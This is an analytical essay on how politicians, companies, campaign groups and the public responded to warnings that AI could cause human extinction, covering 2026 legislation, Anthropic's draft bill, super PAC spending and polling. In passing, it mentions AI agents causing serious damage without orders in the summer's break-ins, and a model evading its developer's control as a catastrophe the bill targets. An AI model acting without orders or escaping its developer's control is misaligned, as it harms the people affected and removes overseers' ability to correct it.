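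This explains attention to the warning better than it explains legislation. In September 2026, Congress had a dramatic event to respond to, half a dozen sponsors and many draft texts, but it still passed no statute. The European Commission proposed the EU's law two years before the alarm of 2023, and California passed SB 53 in a quiet year, so legislators in both places had time to negotiate. California's legislators also don't conduct foreign policy, so they had less need to account for the race with China.

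Measures that a leader could take alone came quickly and were easy to undo. Biden signed his order without Congress's approval, and Trump cancelled it the same way. Ministers created the safety institutes in a few weeks and could rename them just as quickly. The laws in Europe and California took longer to pass, but they have remained in place even though politicians' attitudes have changed.

Competition with China has been the most durable obstacle. It rests on the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to control it, which people who fear extinction reject. Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which is true if that assumption holds. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first will only be the first to lose control, and Sanders told the Senate in February that this was not a race anyone should win. The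 disagreement is about whether alignment will work, so more intelligence about Chinese laboratories won't settle it. A politician who is unsure could still favour an agreement that both countries can check, and Khanna asked Trump and Xi for common inspections and safety standards.

Industry pressure helped to stop SB 1047, but it explains less about Congress's inaction in September 2026, when several leading companies were asking for some kind of federal rules. The calendar mattered more by then, because a bill needs hearings, amendments and floor time, and the House was about to leave for six weeks of campaigning. The members who most wanted action were Democrats, and they also had a reason to wait because they expected to write a stronger law if they won. Several told Solender that they would deal with AI in 2027.

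### Did the warning matter in the midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and AI was an issue in the campaign. Anger about data centres helped shape several important races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the industry's political committees supported in the general election lost. Public First, a rival group that campaigns for AI regulation, called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation.

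That night went well for people who want to restrain AI companies, but it is weak evidence that voters feared extinction. NBC's exit polls found that the economy concerned voters most and that they preferred the Democrats on almost every issue (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). Many Republicans would have lost in such a year regardless of who paid for their advertisements, and opposition to data centres has mostly been about bills and land.

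The election result matters more for what Congress can do next. Lieu and Bill Foster, a physicist from Illinois, want the new House to set up a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. The Democrats' leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to the idea before the election, though members of existing committees may resist giving up jurisdiction. The new committee could make Altman testify again, and its members would probably understand this time that his warning wasn't about jobs. The committee couldn't enact the Sanders bill, which would still need either the signature of a president who calls the danger a hoax or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

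## Who gains from the warning and who gains from dismissing it

On 30 November 2026, four weeks after the midterms, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a letter asking Congress to regulate AI companies, including his own. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, counted five kinds of rule in the letter and described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called the plan regulatory capture. A comment in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want rules that "cement their market position". Some people on the left are suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

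Critics say that when companies warn of extinction, the warning advertises a powerful product, invites rules that big companies can afford and small ones can't, and keeps company leaders at the centre of policymaking. Any of these claims could be true even if the people giving the warning fully believe it.

### Does extinction sell?

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the best case for the advertising claim in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that companies worth a trillion dollars need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He accepts that the danger may be real and accuses nobody of lying, but says the warning helps to sell AI, "intentional or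 not".

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt, and the model did get more press than its rather rambling prose deserved. OpenAI released the full version that November.

But many people warned before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, when the company had no product. Sam Altman made his remark about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched. I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom never ran AI companies. The early warnings did bring in money and staff, but they look more like recruitment than advertising, because OpenAI and Anthropic both recruited people by promising to build AI more safely than others would.

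Serazio's own research also counts against the advertising claim. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Companies advertise AI by showing people using it to organise a book club or write a fan letter, so they apparently don't expect warnings of extinction to attract customers. Serazio could reply that the commercials are for customers and the warnings impress investors. That is possible, but he doesn't measure how warnings affect a company's value, and investors who hear them also learn that governments might restrict the product.

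The suspicion is most reasonable for the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had an obvious reason to seem powerful. Yet Amodei was asking for rules that would delay his company's models and, if Congress adopted them, would probably lower the value of its shares. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the rules would cut Anthropic's value by 20% and investors put the chance of adoption at 5%. The expected loss is then 1%, or $20 billion for a company worth $2 trillion. The benefit of looking both powerful and responsible might be larger. A call for regulation is therefore better evidence of sincerity when Congress seems likely to act on it, and in November 2026 the Senate's main bill had stalled.

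Resignations are harder to explain as marketing. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he gave up his unvested shares and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic was in the middle of a share offering, when no marketing department would have wanted that accusation made. His post may still have made AI seem more powerful, as Serazio says, but that isn't evidence that the company was behind it.

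### Rules that only big companies can afford

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Fixed costs can have this effect because they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. An outside audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.025% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 25% at a start-up with $20 million. In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a conservative commentary, the Patriot Post asks who would benefit most from Amodei's rules.

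Sacks has made a more specific version of this argument against a bill that Anthropic drafted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that the bill would classify any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model and "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for a good AI chip of 2023, reaching that threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. Sacks's objection is therefore sound for any law that relies on computing power alone, though exempting companies below a minimum revenue would answer most of it.

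The lobbying over California's SB 1047 in 2024 doesn't fit well with the theory that large companies want rules to protect them from small rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic first asked for changes, including an end to the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. After the bill's sponsor accepted many of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

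Investors in start-ups also opposed SB 1047, which could have hurt small companies even though its $100 million threshold exempted them. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies give away, and Meta might have stopped giving its models away if it had become liable for what others did with them. Meta opposed the bill as well, so this was not a case of a large company using the law against small ones.

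California's next law, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which applies to Anthropic and exempts nearly every start-up. But Anthropic already did much of what the law requires voluntarily, such as publishing a safety framework, so complying costs it less than it would cost a competitor of the same size without those practices.

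### Anthropic's draft bill

A company can also influence regulation by making the rules too weak to restrain it. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The main criticism of the bill was that its rules were too weak to restrain Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out the draft's main terms. Frontier developers would have to hire outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or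 a model evading its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains why safety advocates disliked the draft bill. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to consider the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it available.

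The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. Hashim concludes that the draft was weaker than the House framework bill and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, but he credits it with better provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

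Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite part of it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints the reply and argues with it point by point. Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's already published proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. The damage thresholds came from California law. He agreed that the wording on state laws needed work, but defended the courts' role because a government could abuse the power to halt a model.

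That last concern is reasonable, especially for a company that the Trump administration had already singled out. Mowshowitz takes it seriously too, but thinks Cimino was wrong to compare the procedure to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards. A factory accident is terrible but limited, whereas people might never recover from losing control of AI, so Mowshowitz would let the government stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

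Sacks and Hashim attacked the same draft for opposite reasons, Sacks because it would cover too many companies and Hashim because it would not restrain the largest. Both could be right, since paperwork that does little for safety can still burden a start-up. But Hashim's complaint is more useful for judging Anthropic's motives. After warning of catastrophe for years, the company drafted a law it was prepared to accept, and that law would make its own models hard to block. The draft was meant to win Republican votes, so it shows how much Anthropic was willing to give up, though the company may have preferred a different law.

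Amodei's letter of 30 November was much tougher. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside companies, and government power to block training as well as releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

The waiting period seems unlikely to favor Anthropic over smaller rivals, because a company at the frontier would have to wait with its newest model while those behind it caught up. Stationing evaluators inside companies is a better example of Stigler's point, because a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to pay for them too. It is less clear whether Anthropic will lobby for the letter or for something like the October draft. Cimino said in October that the company was still working out whether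 its ideas on pacing could become law. If Anthropic's next draft includes the waiting period and the power to block training, the charge that it wants weak rules will be much less convincing.

### A seat at the table

The third claim is about who gets to define the problem. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, begins with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette company executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by talking about enormous future dangers, which makes existing harms look small and lets them argue that only the makers of AI can control it. He doubts that they planned this together, and thinks they more likely noticed that the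 story worked.

Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that such warnings work because politicians and journalists have few ways to challenge technical claims, and because Silicon Valley has encouraged the myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. If the danger comes from their genius, people will naturally ask them for the solution. The opening of Amodei's June essay on regulation, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, fits this argument closely. It compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, whom two hobbits must rouse before an army cuts down his forest.

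Some of the history supports Kayser-Bril and Ball. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. That September, Ursula von der Leyen praised the American companies' voluntary rules moments after repeating the extinction warning. Hashim writes that Anthropic has long justified building frontier models partly by saying they earn it "a seat at the table" in Washington. The AI industry has also been able to give Congress a draft of its own safety law, which few other industries can do.

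But Kayser-Bril attributes the one-sentence extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, though a non-profit organised it and hundreds of academics signed it. The AI Act also ended up with additional duties for the most capable models, which is odd if the warnings were a strategy for avoiding rules. He notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents, and takes this as a sign of how novel the AI companies' approach is. But it may equally mean that telling governments your product could kill everyone is a bad way to avoid regulation.

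By autumn 2026, the companies' access to politicians was bringing them little influence. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said their warnings were running into "political intransigence". Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that lawmakers and the White House increasingly saw AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". Dismissing the warning still left these leaders with a role. Trump's voluntary pact left them with more control over AI safety than they would have under Amodei's plan, which would let government overrule them.

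### When a sincere belief is also useful

Honest belief and self-interest can combine, though many of these arguments assume that an executive is either honest or calculating. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how the two motives combine. Baptists supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained from those laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, with sincere believers as the Baptists and self-interested executives as the bootleggers.

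A person can sincerely believe a warning and also gain from it. A sincere belief can also spread through an industry because it is useful, without anyone being dishonest. People who think AI is too dangerous to build don't found AI companies, and founders who think it is harmless will struggle to recruit researchers who worry about safety. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous, and that careful people should therefore build it first, can recruit those researchers and raise money from donors and investors who share the worry. After a few years, many leaders of successful AI companies will hold that belief, most of them sincerely.

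The profitable part of the companies' argument is the conclusion that they should build the technology. Coxon agreed with his colleagues about the danger but left because he rejected that conclusion. It therefore makes sense to be more sceptical of companies' claim that they must stay at the frontier than of their claim that the frontier is dangerous. People who stay at the companies can be sincere about both, but their shares give them a reason to find the first claim persuasive.

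### The case for going faster

Accelerationists also believe what they say, and many have money at stake. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, argues that technology has been the main source of growth and longer lives, so slowing AI will lead to deaths. It calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies.

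The harm from delaying advanced AI can be roughly estimated. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it by 90 days would lead to about 1.5 million more deaths, or roughly one in 5,000 of the people now alive. A 90-day delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it causes if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.02 percentage points, even without counting future generations. People who think the risk is 10% will find a reduction of that size very plausible. Accelerationists deny that a delay would achieve it, because they think the risk is negligible or expect China to use the 90 days to get ahead.

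Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, object mainly to how people talk about the danger. They define a technopanic as an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology or medium. They name four signs of one: quasi-religious language about the end times, repeated references to dystopian films along with sympathy for violence or uprisings against technology, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about what those controls would cost. They think journalists make the panic worse by competing for the most outlandish claim, and their main example is a June 2023 cover of *TIME* with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". They worry that frightened politicians will pass laws that prevent useful inventions.

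Some of the examples Weiss-Blatt and colleagues give fit the description well. Michael Cuenco of the journal *American Affairs* proposed "putting the AI revolution in a deep freeze" and called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. They are also right that many people who demand a halt never estimate its cost. But their signs identify alarming language, which can accompany true claims as easily as false ones. Their examples also include Max Tegmark's remark that a superintelligence would destroy us because it was competent and had the wrong goals, not because it was evil or conscious. That is a short version of Bostrom's argument, and calling it panic doesn't answer it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues acknowledge that labelling a reaction a technopanic does not make the technology harmless.

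Sacks calls the same thing by a conspiratorial name, the "Doomer Industrial Complex", and blames it for consumers' dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The newspaper adds that he had recently launched his own AI super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The phrase has some basis, because a few donors do pay for many of the institutes, fellowships and campaigns. But it is a weak explanation of public opinion, because the best-funded safety groups had said little about the bills, data centres and jobs that most people were angry about.

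Sacks's theory also conflicts with Serazio's, because warnings that turn people against AI are bad advertising. Both men could be partly right if the same warning attracts investors and repels the public, but then the companies would be giving up customers' goodwill to win over investors.

In September, Sacks joined those who said that worried companies could simply slow down. "Go ahead, you guys are the frontier," he told Amodei (quoted in Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, treated this as a decisive challenge. But the companies wanted to slow down together, and they needed permission for that because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Saunders notes that they had asked Congress for a bill on this problem.

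### What the super PACs spent

The main opponents of strict AI laws organised as Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025. It wants light federal rules that override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described its plan to punish lawmakers who pushed for state rules. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Each has separate arms for Republicans and Democrats.

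Leading the Future's official filings show less money than its announcements did. The committee said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026). Leading the Future (2026) told the Federal Election Commission that it received $25 million from January to March 2026, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts the lead committee's total by the end of March at $75.5 million. The lead committee had therefore raised about $50 million by the end of 2025. The rest of the $125 million presumably went to affiliates, including a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, or had been promised but not yet received.

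| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; Ben Horowitz, $25 million; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, which has given millions to an associated non-profit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on races for Congress | $37.6 million | At most about $41 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores in New York | $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

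The $37.6 million figure comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The $41 million is the rest of the $79 million that, according to Stan, all AI super PACs spent on House and Senate seats, so it may include some smaller groups. Leading the Future had more money, but the two sides spent roughly equal amounts on these races.

Both networks have made their money hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. Anthropic donated to the non-profit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, but money that covers a group's other expenses can free up other donors' money for campaigning.

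The largest contest was the June primary in New York's 12th district, where Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination for Congress. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, more than 40% of it for or against him. Public First, which supported Bores, outspent Leading the Future, which opposed him, by nearly two to one, but he lost to Micah Lasher. The industry gained little from his defeat because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

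After that, both networks became cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, which can make a super PAC look more successful than it is. White (2026) describes this effect in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and it could still advertise a success rate of about 92%.

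Leading the Future spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, its largest outlay on a competitive general election race. Transformer reports that about half came from a new committee that supports data centres. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow writes that the pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

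Public First can't take credit for the opposite result, because most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever network had backed them. White's tracker also covers only Congress, so it leaves out spending on state legislatures, which make most of the binding rules. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI's president and his wife had given $25 million of that money to the side that opposes strict rules. Weeks later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits.

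### Attacks that spread the claim

Bores told The Intercept, which published Sledge's analysis, that the millions spent on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had just lost, so he had an interest in saying this. Still, a race for one House seat became national news largely because an industry tried to defeat a politician who wanted to regulate it. Voters who had never heard of the RAISE Act could now learn that AI investors disliked it enough to spend $8 million against a legislator who helped write it.

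Attacks on "doomers" also spread their warning, because the critics have to say what the doom is. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues reprint Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand for airstrikes on data centres and Dan Hendrycks's argument that evolution will make AI selfish, so their report is also a handy collection of the ideas it opposes. When Trump calls extinction a hoax, his supporters, including those who would never read a letter by scientists, hear about it from someone they trust.

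Attacks on "doomers" have probably made more people aware of the extinction claim without persuading many of them that it is true. Research has found that corrections rarely make people believe the claim being denied, although an earlier study did find this effect. In that 2005 study, by Ian Skurnik and colleagues, older adults who had heard three times that a health claim was false were more likely, three days later, to remember it as true than those who had heard this once.

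## What the public came to believe, and whether other harms lost attention

Pollsters were asking about AI and human extinction years before Donald Trump called the idea a hoax. Since 2016 the polling company YouGov has shown Britons a list of possible causes of extinction and asked them to choose up to three as the most likely. In the first year 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence". The share rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in 2023, around the time of the one-sentence extinction statement, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). AI was the only cause on the list that more people chose at the end of those 15 months than at the start.

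ChatGPT was released in the same period, so the warnings may not be the only cause of the change. About one in ten Britons expected an extinction event in their lifetime, much the same as a year earlier, so some people had apparently changed their minds about the most likely cause without thinking extinction itself more likely. The share who said the government should have realistic plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 44% to 64% in a year, which put AI level with volcanoes and tsunamis but well behind pandemics, at 87%.

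YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are about AI causing the end of the human race. New Humanist gives 39% for 2024. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% from a survey of 1,110 adults around the end of November that year, with very similar wording. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (16% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned). The June figure has a margin of error of about four points. If the March figure has the same margin, the six-point rise has a margin of nearly six points, so it is barely larger than chance might produce.

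Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. One possible reason is that AI companies and the Trump administration had grown closer, which would make liberals more suspicious of both, but the figures don't show why people changed their minds.

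### How the wording changes the answer

In August 2025, YouGov gave the list of causes to another sample of Americans, seven weeks after 43% of Americans had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Only 16% chose AI, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). Someone who is very frightened of AI but even more frightened of war, climate change and disease won't choose it, so the results show how AI ranks among the dangers but are a poor measure of how much people fear it.

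The list can also mislead about politics because respondents had only three choices. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats used one of theirs on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for AI. This may explain why 18% of Republicans chose AI and 12% of Democrats did, a gap that seems to contradict the finding about liberals.

A vaguer question gets much more agreement. In a YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults, 75% said they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. The question set no deadline, and respondents could take "a threat to humanity" to mean mass unemployment or the loss of human contact as well as extinction.

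Surveys that ask for a probability have a different problem, which is that the most common answer can be far from the median. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research group, reports that when it earlier asked Americans for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was about 15%. A journalist could truthfully report either that Americans most often consider the risk tiny or that about half of them put it at 15% or more. The median is also three times the 5% that AI researchers gave for outcomes as bad as extinction, although the two questions differed.

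Even polls on whether extinction is likely have produced different results. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Seven months later, only 27% of registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, in a poll reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The gap probably comes at least partly from differences between the polls, because belief in the danger is unlikely to have halved while AI was advancing quickly. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", since some people may take it to mean the ruin of society, and the second poll left out adults who weren't registered to vote.

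### The polls after Coxon's resignation

Several American pollsters asked about extinction within three weeks of Jacob Coxon's post. Politico commissioned its poll from Public First, a London company that shares its name with the American campaign network. The Express Tribune reports that 17% called the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity almost certain, 20% called it significant and 26% called it moderate. Headlines gave the combined figure of 63%, but 37% rated the risk above moderate. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump's.

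At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking mainly of terrorists or hostile governments rather than the loss of control Coxon had warned about.

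| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | British public | Up to three most likely causes of extinction | 17% chose AI |
| YouGov | August 2025 | 1,128 US adults | The same | 16% chose AI |
| YouGov | June 2025 | 1,112 US adults | Concern about AI ending the human race | 43% concerned |
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% likely |
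| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | US adults | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

The last three rows come from three different questions, so they do not establish that fear surged over the summer. Pollsters who repeated a question found less change. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Americans'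 general view of AI became more negative around the time ChatGPT was released and then stayed much the same. Neither question mentions extinction, so fear of it could still have grown.

People may also agree with a poll question about the danger without having heard the claim before, because the question itself describes it. In 2023 YouGov asked Britons what first came to mind about AI, and only 17% thought of its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought of everyday matters such as jobs. By September 2026 more people evidently had a view on the warnings. About half the respondents in Politico's poll said that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

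The options a poll offers also affect how many people seem to want AI development to stop. In Politico's poll, 48% favored a pause and 31% favored carrying on. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted slower development but not a stop. Campaigners for a ban and campaigners for moderate regulation can therefore both claim public support.

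### A danger that few voters put first

People can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still vote on other issues, such as food prices. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't make AI a priority. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. This is barely higher than the 6% among all voters, so expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether someone treated AI as a political priority.

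Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives. Jain compares it to abortion, where polls gave little indication of how angry voters would be before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. If Jain is right, a low ranking in June is a poor guide to what voters would do after a disaster.

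Using a chatbot doesn't show that someone's fear of human extinction from AI is insincere, because one person giving up chatbots won't make a superintelligence any less likely. SmarterArticles still calls it strange that people read a warning of extinction and then ask a chatbot to write an email. In the October 2025 poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The low priority people give the issue is better evidence of how sincere their fear is, since people who want new laws can vote and call politicians.

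### The weakest message and the biggest reaction

The Seismic Foundation found that people ranked existential risk last among their worries about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) then tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The two results are not fully independent, because Trippenbach and Scala both work for Seismic.

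In June 2025 Seismic also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but respondents ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI's effects than respondents overall.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes overwhelming, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own experience. Their evidence for the third reason comes from internet searches. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and people rarely searched for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August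 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots and parents could easily imagine losing a child.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is hard for this theory to explain because it affected public opinion despite being about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This is plausible, but it also implies that warnings about AI could become more effective once people had seen AI systems cause serious trouble.

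Ten months after the results were published, Coxon's warning of extinction drew a larger public reaction than any other message about AI in 2026. The break-ins that summer had given people an example of AI agents doing serious damage without orders, which fits the theory's account of what makes a danger feel real. People also heard the warning through news coverage of an insider who had resigned and colleagues who backed him, rather than as one of several themes in a survey.

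A message can also do badly in a test and still spread widely, because a test measures its effect on a whole sample, while a post needs only a small minority to share it. Suppose 5% of viewers share a post and each share reaches 30 new people. Every 100 viewers then bring in 150 more, so the audience keeps growing. If only 3% share it, every 100 viewers bring in 90, and it gradually stops spreading. A few people may feel they must pass on the most frightening message, even if most would rather not think about it.

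Much of the puzzle disappears, though, if getting people's attention is different from mobilising them. Trippenbach and colleagues were interested in sustained pressure for new laws. Coxon's post reached an enormous audience and prompted a rush of statements from politicians, but Congress passed nothing, and two months later voters were most concerned about the economy. The tests may have been right about what moves people to act but a poor guide to what they will read and share. Repeating the test with a real insider's statement alongside an equally dramatic story about jobs would show how much the messenger matters.

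### The argument that extinction is a distraction

Long before Coxon's post, critics were already arguing that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is causing now. The scientific journal *Nature* argued this in a June 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It said that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race each other, attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion. It concluded, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

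*Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in The Intercept six days after Coxon's post, makes a similar case. Lennard sets aside what the executives believe and argues that their warnings give everyone "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with AI's known harms. She found the timing suspicious because people of different political views were starting to unite against data centres and AI in classrooms. Her version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, so evidence that Coxon or Dario Amodei is sincere doesn't refute it.

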